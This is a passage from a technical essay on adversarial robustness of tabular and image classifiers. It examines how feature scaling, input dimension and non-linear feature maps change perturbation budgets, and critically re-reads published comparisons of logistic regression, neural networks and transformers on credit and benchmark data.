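Someone who compared budgets of 3.76 and 0.066 across two papers might conclude that one model was 57 times as robust as the other. The attacks also differ in which feature lowers the score most. In raw units, the interest rate accounts for 76% of the fall in the score and income for 0.02%, because a 3.76-euro change in income is negligible. In the [0,1] version, income accounts for 64%. Even the raw budget depends on the bank's choice of units, falling from 3.76 to 3.18 if income is recorded in thousands of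 euros.

Comparing two models on the same inputs is fair, but their ranking can still depend on how the inputs are scaled. Suppose a second classifier has standardised weights (0.5, −0.8, 1.4) and a constant of 0.34, and also gives this customer a score of 1.24.

| | Minimum budget, standardised | Minimum budget, [0,1] |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.496 | 0.066 |
| Second classifier | 0.459 | 0.081 |

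The second classifier is easier to fool than the first when features are standardised, but harder to fool when they are scaled to [0,1]. It relies on the interest rate, whose range spans only 4 standard deviations, whereas the first relies on income, whose range spans 10. The same [0,1] budget therefore lets the attack move income 2.5 times as many standard deviations as the interest rate, which affects the first classifier most. Each ranking is correct for its own scaling, so anyone claiming that one model is less sensitive than another needs to state the scaling used.

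### Converting a budget

To convert a raw budget, divide it by each feature's standard deviation:

εᵢ(standardised) = ε(raw) / σᵢ

A raw budget of 1 becomes 0.00005 for income, 0.1 for age and 0.5 for the rate in standardised units. The cube of allowed raw changes therefore becomes a box that is 10,000 times as long along the rate as along income. Similarly, a cube of budget ε in standardised space becomes a raw box that extends εσᵢ in each direction along feature i. A budget in one space has no single equivalent in the other unless all the standard deviations are equal.

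Dividing a feature by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to that feature. FGSM therefore moves each feature in the same direction in every row of the three-budget table, and only the step lengths differ. If a model takes standardised features as input, an evaluator who wants a budget in raw units can use the same attack code with a separate ε for each feature.

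*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) generalises this by replacing the constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the evaluator chooses the matrix Ω. If Ω is diagonal, feature i may change by up to ε / Ωᵢᵢ under the maximum norm, so entries of 1/σᵢ in raw space reproduce the standardised budget. If ΩᵀΩ is the inverse covariance matrix and the norm is Euclidean, the constraint limits the Mahalanobis distance, and a change that goes against the correlations uses more of the budget. This is a sensible way to handle correlated columns, but a covariance matrix records only linear relations and doesn't identify which columns an attacker can change.

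*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) contains a good example of explicit conversion. Ma trained networks to predict whether the gold price in Shanghai would rise the next day, using pictures drawn from the last 15 trading days, and defined every budget on pixels between 0 and 1. When a network reads standardised pixels, the code divides the budget and the PGD step size by the channel's standard deviation, and converts the clipping limits to (0 − μ)/σ and (1 − μ)/σ. For example, if a channel had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a budget of 1/255 would become 0.0196 and the limits would become −0.5 and 4.5. All the pixels in a channel share one standard deviation, so the sides of the cube differ only between the two channels.

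Because the budget is given in grey levels, a reader can see how small the changes were. With a budget of a quarter of one grey level, PGD lowered one image network's Matthews correlation from 0.082 on clean images to −0.999, on a scale where 1 means all predictions are right, 0 is chance and −1 means all are wrong. The source images are 8-bit files, so saving the altered picture in the same format would round the perturbation away completely. Ma treats the attack as a stress test of the representation and does not claim that anyone could manipulate the market this way.

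The budgets in the original FGSM paper are easy to quote without their units. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, 0.1 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.007 on ImageNet. The digits had pixel values from 0 to 1. The ImageNet budget was one step of an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's input scale. One step is 0.004 on a 0-to-1 scale, so the network's scale must have covered a wider range. For CIFAR-10, a footnote links to the preprocessing code and gives the resulting standard deviation as roughly 0.5.

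So the CIFAR-10 budget, at which a network misclassified 87.15% of the images, was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Ordinary CIFAR-10 pixels have a deviation of about 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the preprocessing only shifted and stretched the pixels, 0.1 corresponds to about 10 grey levels out of 255. Without the footnote, one reader might take it for a fraction of the pixel range, which would be 25 levels, and another for a tenth of a deviation, which would be 5. (If the preprocessing also mixed neighbouring pixels together, no single pixel budget corresponds to it.)

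### More features, smaller budgets

Two budgets in the same units can still differ in difficulty if the inputs have different numbers of features. Suppose an input has n independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1 within a class. Every feature has mean +m in the positive class and −m in the negative class, and the classes are equally common. The most accurate classifier adds the features and predicts the class from the sign of the sum.

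For a positive example, the sum has mean nm and standard deviation √n. The accuracy is therefore Φ(m√n), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. At the centre of the class, the score is nm and the L1 norm of the weights is n, so

minimum adversarial budget = nm / n = m

If the total separation m√n is fixed at 2, the accuracy stays at Φ(2) = 97.7% for any n, but m = 2/√n shrinks as n grows. FGSM lowers the sum by εn, so the adversarial accuracy is Φ(2 − ε√n).

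| Features n | Minimum budget at the class centre | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy under random ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 97.7% |

(Standardisation divides by the overall deviation, √(1 + m²), which is slightly above 1. That would lower the first budget by 2% and the others by less.)

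The Euclidean distance from the class centre to the boundary is 2 in every row, but the length of the attack's step, ε√n, grows with the number of inputs n. By the same formula, the budget needed to reach the boundary from the class centre would be 0.005 for an image with 150,528 inputs and 0.37 for a table with 30 columns. A budget that is small for a table can therefore be very large for an image, even when both are measured in standard deviations.

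An attacker with a budget of m can lower every feature of each positive example by m and raise every feature of each negative example by m. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can get more than half of the examples right on average.

The budget shrinks when a fixed amount of information is spread over more features, so that each one is weaker. Adding features is not enough on its own. If every new feature had the same mean difference as the old ones, m would not change, so the budget at the centre would stay at m and the accuracy would rise.

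Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that the same square-root growth occurs in a wide class of ReLU networks with random initial weights, almost regardless of architecture. For weights of a fixed size, the effect of a sign step grows in proportion to n. Standard initialisation makes typical weights shrink like 1/√n, so the effect grows like √n instead.

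They then trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. Accuracy was the same at every size, while the average L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew like √n and the networks became easier to fool. (Attack budgets in the paper are fractions of the pixel range, but the budgets used in training are in normalised units, which the reader has to multiply by 0.2 to compare.)

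Copying pixels adds no information, and it doesn't have to reduce robustness. A network could average each block of copies, and the average would move by no more than ε because no copy does. A network for the enlarged photographs can therefore be as robust as the one for small images, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. PGD training came close, with about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size. In the normal-distribution example, by contrast, the data and the budget rule out a robust classifier.

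Other theorists attribute adversarial examples to high-dimensional geometry in general. They argue that if each class spreads smoothly through a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to a boundary of any classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that image data do not spread out like that, and the objection has held up well. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the volume that image classes occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With their estimates, one well-known theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, and therefore uninformative.

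Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that vulnerability increased with image size even when the extra pixels were not copies of existing ones. They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained separate networks at each size. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared pixel change needed for a 90% attack success rate fell from the smallest size to the largest by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and over 20 on AI-generated pictures.

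If the scores stay the same size, the √n rule predicts that the typical pixel change falls by a factor of 400/64 = 6.25, and its square by a factor of 39. For undefended networks on those two collections, the factor ranged from 6.5 to over 130. The direction therefore agrees with the rule, but the range is too wide to determine the exponent. The attacks were also Euclidean and, unlike FGSM, did not change every pixel equally.

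One of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' models resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before a frozen image encoder reads it, so the encoder's input has the same dimension at all four resolutions. On the food photographs, the required squared change still fell by a factor of 6.5. That drop is hard to attribute to network size, and it cannot come from a larger encoder input. It could come from more detail in the pictures, or from more freedom for the attack if it acts before the resizing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. The number of directions open to an attacker is also separate from the number of inputs, and *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) varies the number of directions directly by confining perturbations to a subspace.

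### Non-linear feature maps

Standardisation treats each feature separately and by a fixed factor. Most feature maps combine raw inputs, and then the conversion depends on the record.

Let u be the raw input and x = φ(u) the feature vector. For a small raw change η,

φ(u + η) ≈ φ(u) + Jη, with Jᵢⱼ = ∂φᵢ/∂uⱼ

J is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the raw input u. If each raw number can change by at most ε, feature i can change by up to about ε Σⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|. For standardisation, J is diagonal with entries 1/σᵢ, so this limit is ε/σᵢ. For other feature maps, J generally also has non-zero off-diagonal entries, which vary with u.

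Suppose a customer spent a = 100 euros this week and b = 50 last week, and the features are the total a + b and the ratio a/b. The Jacobian at this record is

| | Change in a | Change in b |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio | 0.02 | −0.04 |

With a raw budget of 5 euros for each amount, the total can rise by 10 and the ratio can rise by about 0.3, but not both at once. The total rises most when both amounts go up, which lowers the ratio slightly. The ratio rises most when a goes up and b goes down, which leaves the total unchanged. In feature space, the square of allowed raw changes becomes a slanted parallelogram, and the rectangle around it has corners that no allowed raw change can reach. FGSM on the features moves to a corner of a rectangle, so it can combine changes in the total and the ratio that the raw budget doesn't allow.

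The parallelogram also differs between customers. Here the ratio can rise from 2 to 2.33. For a customer who spent 100 euros this week and 10 last week, the same 5-euro budget can raise it from 10 to 21. A feature budget that suits one customer is therefore far too small or too large for the other.

Feature-space and raw-space FGSM can perturb a record in opposite directions. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and J the Jacobian of the features with respect to the raw input. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the raw input is Jᵀg. Feature-space FGSM moves along sign(g) and raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, while raw-space FGSM moves along sign(Jᵀg) and raises it by about ε‖Jᵀg‖₁. The ratio of these increases depends on both the model and the record, so no constant converts one into the other.

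Many feature vectors also don't correspond to any raw input. If we add the difference a − b as a third feature, the customer becomes (150, 50, 2). Because there are only two raw numbers, the possible vectors form a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional feature space, and nearly every step moves off it. If the total and the difference both rise by 10, then a must be 110 and b must still be 50, so the ratio must be 2.2. An attack that makes those two changes but lowers the ratio produces a vector that no customer could have.

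A perturbed feature vector may not correspond to any raw input, even when the raw input has many values. The shares in a colour histogram add up to 1 however many pixels the image has, so no change to the image can raise every share. Even when a matching raw input exists, it may be far from the original.

Ma's pictures have the same problem. One of them begins as a grid of 15 market indicators over 15 days, which the code enlarges to 256 × 256 pixels by copying. The 65,536 pixels therefore contain only 225 separate values, each filling a block of about 17 × 17 pixels. A pixel attack can give neighbours in the same block different values, which no grid would produce. The code also stretches each indicator's row to run from black to white within the 15 days, so an attack that dims the brightest block in a row leaves a picture the code could not produce. The stretching also means that one grey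 level represents a larger change in an indicator the more that indicator varied over the 15 days. The conversion can therefore express a perturbation in pixel values but not in indicator values. Testing only perturbations that correspond to possible records would require a different experiment.

### Looking for a common scale

The simplest alternative to the standard deviation is a fraction of each feature's range. This also removes the units, and flipping any yes/no flag requires a change of exactly 1, whether the flag is common or rare. However, the range depends on the two most extreme rows, so it usually grows with the dataset, and a typing error distorts it even more than it distorts the standard deviation. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles would resist outliers, but it is zero for a flag that is true in 1% of the rows.

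Distance between classes is a more ambitious scale. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far each image is, in the maximum norm, from the nearest image of another class. They compared the smallest such distance in each training set with the budget that researchers usually apply:

| Images | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
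|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

(The caption gives the ratios as 3 to 7, which leaves out the last row. For SVHN, the figure excludes three duplicate or noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet needed similar cleaning.)

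If every pair of examples from different classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is right everywhere within r of every example. Moving an example by less than r changes its distance to each class by less than r, so its own class stays less than r away and every other class stays more than r away. All four ratios of separation to budget exceed 2, so the closeness of the classes does not explain a network's failure on these images at the usual budget. If the budget exceeds half the distance between two examples from different classes, the boxes around them overlap and no classifier can be right throughout both.

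I would trust this scale much less for tabular data. Two customers with identical records can have different outcomes, which makes the smallest distance between classes zero. A sample can also look well separated when the underlying classes overlap. In the example with 10,000 features, even the closest of a million pairs from opposite classes would typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations in some feature. Half that distance suggests a classifier could withstand budgets above 2, but a budget of 0.02 is enough to make the classes indistinguishable. Yang and colleagues accept that separation in a dataset does not prove separation in the distribution it came from.

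A single distance for the whole dataset is also crude, because it has to be small enough for the places where two classes nearly touch, even if it could be much larger elsewhere. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) therefore gives each point its own region, made up of everything closer to that point than to the oppositely labelled data. This avoids using a single radius, but which points count as closer still depends on how the features are scaled. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) applies class distance to corrupted inputs, and that distance also depends on the scaling.

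The budget also has a physical meaning for tabular data if it is based on measurement error, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about 8-bit images. Suppose the bank knows income to within 1,000 euros and age to within half a year, and knows the interest rate exactly because it sets the rate itself. The worst combination of errors would lower the savings customer's score by 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. The score is 1.24, so the prediction withstands errors 12 times as large. This scale is the easiest to explain to a bank, but it requires an error estimate for every column and has little bearing on deliberate fraud.

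The last candidate compares the attack with random noise of the same maximum size. For a linear model, the ratio of their effects on the score is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The budget cancels, so the ratio stays the same when every feature is rescaled by the same factor, but it still changes when features are rescaled by different factors. For the savings classifier, the ratio is 1.64 on standardised features, 1.26 on raw features and 1.44 on features scaled to [0,1].

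The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the score, so a record far from the boundary gets the same value as one right next to it. The ratio's maximum still rises with the number of features, from 10 for a table with 100 columns to 388 for an image with 150,528 inputs.

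## Comparisons in which every model reads the same features

Changing the scaling reversed the ranking of the two savings classifiers, so a comparison between model families is fair only if every model receives the same features in the same units. Several studies have compared models this way with white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the model under test.

### Digits and loan grades

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade both support vector machines and neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues then compared several models on the same handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25:

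| Model | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The linear softmax model did worst. A logistic regression that only had to tell 3s from 7s did almost as badly, with its error rate rising from 1.6% to 99%. But at this budget the softmax model and the maxout network were both close to total failure, so the 10-point gap between them is weak evidence of which would fail first as the budget grows.

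Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, applied FGSM to standardised tabular data. They used 421,095 applications to LendingClub, an online lender that grades each loan from A to G, to train and test a neural network that predicts the grade. Its test accuracy was 94.46%. They standardised and perturbed 44 continuous features and left six discrete ones unperturbed. Perturbations that changed each feature by an average of 1.3% made the network misclassify 95% of the loans. The study didn't include a classical classifier, so its results can't be used to rank classifier families.

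The way a perturbation's size is measured affects how attacks rank. Sarkar and colleagues used the average percentage change per feature, and FGSM was less efficient by that measure than the other attacks they tested. The same happens in the savings example, where FGSM reaches the boundary by moving all three features by 0.496. Lowering only income, the most heavily weighted feature, takes a change of 1.03, which averages 0.34 over the three features. FGSM keeps the largest change to any feature as small as possible, but its average change is larger than that of the attack on income alone.

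### A budget that breaks everything

He and colleagues (2024) studied how noticeable attacks on tabular data are. They attacked a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network on five datasets, all at ε = 0.3. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by FGSM success rate, both in percent.

| Table | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
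| Adult (income) | 85.3 / 85.0 | 85.4 / 84.8 | 85.2 / 84.7 |
| German credit | 80.5 / 80.7 | 80.5 / 80.7 | 79.0 / 76.6 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 79.6 / 79.3 | 80.0 / 79.8 | 81.1 / 80.8 |
| Diabetes | 76.6 / 75.0 | 76.6 / 75.8 | 75.3 / 72.7 |
| Breast cancer | 98.3 / 96.9 | 97.4 / 98.4 | 97.4 / 96.9 |

The success rates nearly repeat the clean accuracies, so they are a poor measure of vulnerability. He and colleagues define success as the share of perturbed examples that the model gets wrong. If an attack flips every answer of a two-class model, only the answers that were originally right end up wrong, so the success rate equals the clean accuracy. Attack code does this if it steps away from the model's own prediction instead of the true label. This is the most likely explanation here, and it means that the attack flipped almost every answer and that the success rates differ between models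 mostly because their clean accuracies do.

Some of the remaining differences are tiny. The breast cancer rates for every attack and model are multiples of 1/64, which suggests each was measured on 64 tumour records. If so, the support vector machine's rate is higher by just one record. He and colleagues describe how they encoded categories but not how they scaled the numerical columns, so the budget of 0.3 also has no stated unit.

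### Reading a robustness curve

Models can't be ranked at a perturbation budget where all of them fail or none do. A robustness curve shows a model's results at many budgets, but two models' curves can cross, and this can happen for more than one reason.

Suppose one model has a steep curve and another a flat one:

| Adversarial accuracy | ε = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
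| Steep model | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Flat model | 80% | 75% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

The steep model is more accurate than the flat model under perturbation at a budget of 0.05, equally accurate at 0.1 and less accurate at 0.2. Its lead at 0.05 comes from its higher accuracy on clean data. The flat model has the lower attack success rate at every budget above zero. At 0.05, it loses 6% of its correct answers, while the steep model loses 11%.

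Curves can also cross when clean accuracies are equal, because models differ in how their minimum adversarial budgets are distributed across the examples. Suppose two models classify every example correctly. The first has a minimum budget of 0.15 for every example, and the second has 0.05 for half of the examples and 0.4 for the rest. At ε = 0.1, the attack changes none of the first model's answers and half of the second's. At ε = 0.2, it changes all of the first model's answers but still only half of the second's. The first model is robust to small changes on every example and the second is robust to larger changes on half of them, so neither ranking is more correct.

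If a study tests perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 but nothing between them, a model that fails at 0.11 gets the same curve as one that fails at 0.29.

### Averaging over the budgets

Rajhans and Khawarey reduce the curve to one number, which they call the Robustness Index. It is the area under the accuracy curve divided by the largest budget tested:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

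The index has a simple meaning if the attack always finds the worst case. An example with minimum budget r counts as correct until ε reaches r, and an example that the model misclassifies from the start has r = 0. Averaging over examples and budgets then gives

RI = average of min(r, ε_max) / ε_max

So the index is the average minimum budget, with every value above ε_max cut down to ε_max. The cut-off decides the ranking of the steep and flat models:

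| Average accuracy over budgets | Up to 0.1 | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep model | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Flat model | 75% | 70% | 65% |

An evaluator can therefore make either model score better than the other by choosing the cut-off. The average also doesn't show the shape of the curve. The two models tie at a cut-off of 0.2, although one makes half as many errors as the other on unperturbed data.

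Rajhans and Khawarey standardised their features and tested perturbations of up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their phishing and intrusion networks have the same design, and they tested no classical classifier. Under FGSM, the phishing network's index was 0.615 and the intrusion network's was 0.692, although the intrusion network had lower clean accuracy (74% against 91%). They attribute the difference to how the networks spread their decisions over the features. Dividing each index by clean accuracy widens the gap to 0.68 against 0.94, so the intrusion network lost a far smaller share of its clean accuracy. But the networks use different datasets, with 30 and 42 features, and a change of a tenth of a standard deviation may not be equally serious in both.

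An index can also conceal an impossible curve. After adversarial training, the intrusion network had a clean accuracy of 0.73 and an index of 0.92 under PGD. A curve that starts at 0.73 can average 0.92 only if the attack makes the network much more accurate, which a worst-case attack never does. Either the attack failed badly or the number is wrong, and a plotted curve would have made the problem obvious. (The paper also gives the untrained baseline as both 0.692 and 0.67.)

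### Four models on eleven tables

The largest comparison is *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025). It covers logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) and two transformers built for tables, which use attention layers to relate columns. The eleven tables range from 569 to a million rows and from 5 to 105 columns. He and colleagues scaled numerical features to [0,1] instead of standardising them, and tested perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 1.

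They conclude that logistic regression was consistently the most vulnerable model on the eight tables with only numerical columns, and that the transformers were sturdier than the other two models on the three tables that also contain categories. Their own list of budgets fits this poorly. For each model and table, it gives the ε at which the FGSM success rate stops rising. All four models share the same value on four tables. On the other seven they differ:

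| Table | Logistic regression | Perceptron | TabTransformer | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Electricity | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| COMPAS | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| house_16H | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| jm1 (software defects) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| phoneme (speech sounds) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

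The attack's success rate against logistic regression levels off at a larger budget than against the perceptron on four tables, at a smaller one on two and at the same one on five. On the numerical tables, it never levels off at a smaller budget. This doesn't prove that logistic regression is more robust, because a success rate can climb early and then keep rising slowly as the budget grows, or level off early at a low value. But these budgets aren't enough to support the claim that logistic regression is "consistently the most vulnerable".

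Part of this result may come from how the benchmark calculates attack success. The formula includes examples the model already misclassified, so each curve starts at the clean error rate. Logistic regression was the least accurate model on six of the eight numerical tables. On house_16H, its curve would start at 30%, compared with 14% for the perceptron.

The training may also have put logistic regression at a disadvantage. He et al. trained all four models for 20 passes over the data in batches of 512 rows, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. The breast cancer table has 398 training rows, which fit in one batch, so each model received only 20 updates. On the largest table, each received about 27,000. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so 20 updates move it by only about 0.02. On house_16H there were 640 updates, and logistic regression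 reached an accuracy of 70%, against 86% for the perceptron. Some of that gap may be due to training that stopped too early rather than to the limits of a linear model.

An unfinished fit could also explain the sudden jumps that He and colleagues saw in logistic regression's curves. In a linear model, each record's minimum budget is its score divided by the L1 norm of the weights. If nearly all records have similar scores, their minimum budgets are also similar, and most labels change at once when ε reaches them.

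On the tables with categories, FGSM did not reach the same columns in every model. It changed between 40% and 52% of the one-hot columns for logistic regression, but almost none for the three networks. FGSM moves every feature whose gradient isn't zero, whatever its type, so a rate near zero suggests that no gradient reached those columns, perhaps because the networks looked up each category in a stored list of vectors. He and colleagues instead interpret the low rate as a bias of the attacks towards numerical features. PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns in every model. Its random starting point alone would do that, because about half of the random moves from 0 are downwards and clipping undoes them.

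This matters most on Adult, where 99 of the 105 columns are one-hot. The attack on logistic regression could change the six numerical columns and about half of the one-hot columns, while the attack on a network could change only the numerical ones. A larger budget for the network under those conditions doesn't show that it is less sensitive than logistic regression.

Under the basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step several times, the attack success rate against the FT-Transformer on MiniBooNE fell from 100% to about 40% at the largest perturbation budget. He and colleagues suspected that the steps were overshooting. When they cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the success rate stayed high, so the model had looked robust to large perturbations only because of the attack's settings.

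### Credit scoring on two lending platforms

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, compared how well logistic regression, a feed-forward neural network and an FT-Transformer predicted repayment on about 396,000 LendingClub loans. As in the benchmark, continuous features ranged from 0 to 1. The attack used ε = 0.1 and changed only four continuous features that an applicant could plausibly misreport: income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balance and the share of available credit in use. It pushed predictions for defaulting borrowers towards "fully paid" and left other borrowers' data unchanged, because only those who would default gain from the deception.

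Their main outcome measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random repaid loan above a random default, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They repeated the experiment with the same attack and budget on loans from a second platform, Prosper.

| | LendingClub, clean | LendingClub, FGSM | Drop | Prosper, clean | Prosper, FGSM | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.042 | 0.702 | 0.666 | 0.036 |
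| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.028 | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.110 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.037 | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.068 |

Under FGSM, logistic regression lost the most on LendingClub and the neural network lost the least. On Prosper the order reversed completely, and the network lost three times as much as logistic regression. Niewzwaag and colleagues correctly stress that their findings about adversarial training did carry over to Prosper.

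Chance in how the data were split probably doesn't explain the Prosper result. The two models' attacked AUCs differed by 0.078, while the standard deviation across the five splits was 0.020 for logistic regression and 0.029 for the network. The cause is less clear. Prosper's test sets were about a sixteenth of the size of LendingClub's, and its features predicted repayment much less well. Under those conditions, a flexible model might rely more on the four features that the attack can change, but the study doesn't test this.

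The two budgets may not be equal either. In the uncleaned LendingClub data, the highest annual income was about 8.7 million dollars and the standard deviation about 62,000, so a tenth of the range was 14 standard deviations. For the debt-to-income ratio, which had a maximum of 9,999, a tenth of the range was 55 standard deviations. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling but don't report the thresholds. The same ε = 0.1 could therefore be a moderate change in one column and a very large one in another, and these relative sizes probably differ between the platforms.

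Accuracy would have been a poor measure here. About 80% of the LendingClub borrowers repaid, so a rule that approves everyone is right about 80% of the time, and perturbing the features cannot change its decisions. The three models had about the same accuracy under FGSM (80.1%, 80.0% and 80.4%). ROC AUC gives the rule 0.5, because it ranks borrowers no better than random guessing.

Accuracy and ROC AUC can also change very differently as the perturbation budget grows. In a preliminary test that let FGSM change features freely, accuracy fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, while ROC AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.57. A reader who saw only the accuracy curve would think that the larger budget had little effect on the model.

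The share of defaults that each model detects shows more directly which model catches fewer defaulters under attack. On LendingClub, this share fell from 75.8% to 65.0% for logistic regression, from 77.3% to 69.8% for the neural network and from 75.9% to 65.6% for the transformer. These falls correspond to attack success rates on the defaults of about 14%, 10% and 14%. The neural network still performs best, but logistic regression and the transformer are now almost level.

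After adversarial training on FGSM examples, the study's logistic regression detected 86.8% of the defaults under attack but only 71.0% without one. That is impossible if the attack used the model's own gradient, because the FGSM step on a linear model moves every default's score towards "fully paid" and so cannot increase the number detected. The perturbed test records must have come from another model, probably the logistic regression trained on clean data.

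Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute the improvement to the trained model learning to recognise the fixed shift that the attack adds. Only defaults receive the shift, so it identifies them to the model. An applicant who knew about the new model would choose a different perturbation. Those results therefore do not show white-box sensitivity, and only the models trained on clean data can be compared.

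Sarkar and colleagues also studied LendingClub loans, and perturbations averaging 1.3% per feature fooled a network on 95% of the records. This is far above the 10% success rate on defaults, mainly because the attack could change 44 features instead of four, and because the network chose among seven neighbouring grades instead of two outcomes, which puts many more loans close to a boundary. The quality of the networks explains little of the difference.

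### Differences other than the model family

Models from different families that read the same features also differ in clean accuracy, and usually in regularisation and tuning. In the TabAttackBench comparison, the three networks had dropout, which switches off random units during training, and logistic regression had no equivalent. In the credit study, Niewzwaag and colleagues chose settings by hand in pilot runs and deliberately avoided a thorough search.

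These choices can matter more than the model family. In the duplicated-column example, two logistic regressions made the same predictions, but their minimum budgets differed by a factor of 2.6. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger maxout network on FGSM examples and cut its error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. That 71.5-point drop within one family is larger than the 44.5-point gap between the best and worst of their three original models. Training on two kinds of random noise with the same maximum size hardly helped, giving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, so exposure to altered digits alone does not explain the improvement.

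The random seed matters when gaps between models are small. Niewzwaag and colleagues report a second set of LendingClub results, averaged over several ways of splitting the data. In this set, logistic regression's drop is 0.041 and the neural network's is 0.032, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.014 to 0.009. The transformer's ROC AUC under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary, is 0.856 in one set and 0.872 in the other. That difference of 0.016 is larger than the gap between logistic regression and the network under FGSM in either set. He and colleagues' benchmark uses a single split, so it can't show whether a small difference would hold under another split.

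A better design would fit each family several times, with different regularisation strengths and seeds, and compare the models that reach similar clean accuracy. If every logistic regression then needed a smaller perturbation budget than every network, the result would be evidence about the families. None of these studies does this, so each compares only particular fitted models.

### No consistent ranking

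On this evidence, no family is consistently the most or the least sensitive. The linear model did worse than the neural network on handwritten digits and LendingClub loans, but much better on Prosper loans. In the benchmark, the order of these two models changes from table to table. Transformers as a group are not consistently less sensitive either, since the FT-Transformer lost more than the plain network on LendingClub but less on Prosper.

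There is even less evidence for standardised features. Both recent comparisons between logistic regression and neural networks used features scaled to [0,1]. Sarkar and colleagues standardised their features, as did Rajhans and Khawarey, but both studies tested only neural networks. Scholten's thesis compares linear models with a neural network on tabular features, but the data are synthetic and the result depends on the strength of the attack.

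## Transferred perturbations and models without gradients

Those comparisons leave out tree ensembles, which are among the most widely used models for tabular data. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so if a paper reports "FGSM on a random forest", the direction of the step must have come from something other than the forest's own gradient, and the result depends heavily on that source.

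### One threshold

Suppose a decision tree has a single split, on standardised income. It predicts that a customer will open a savings account if income is above 0.30, and that they won't otherwise. It correctly predicts that a customer at 0.29 won't open one. Raising that customer's income by any amount more than 0.01 changes the prediction, so the minimum adversarial budget is 0.01.

### Borrowing another model's gradient

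In a transfer attack, the evaluator trains a differentiable model, the surrogate, on the same features, runs FGSM on it and gives the altered records to the tree. (Evaluators also transfer perturbations between models that do have gradients, for example from linear models to TabPFN, and between input spaces, from pixels to image descriptors.)

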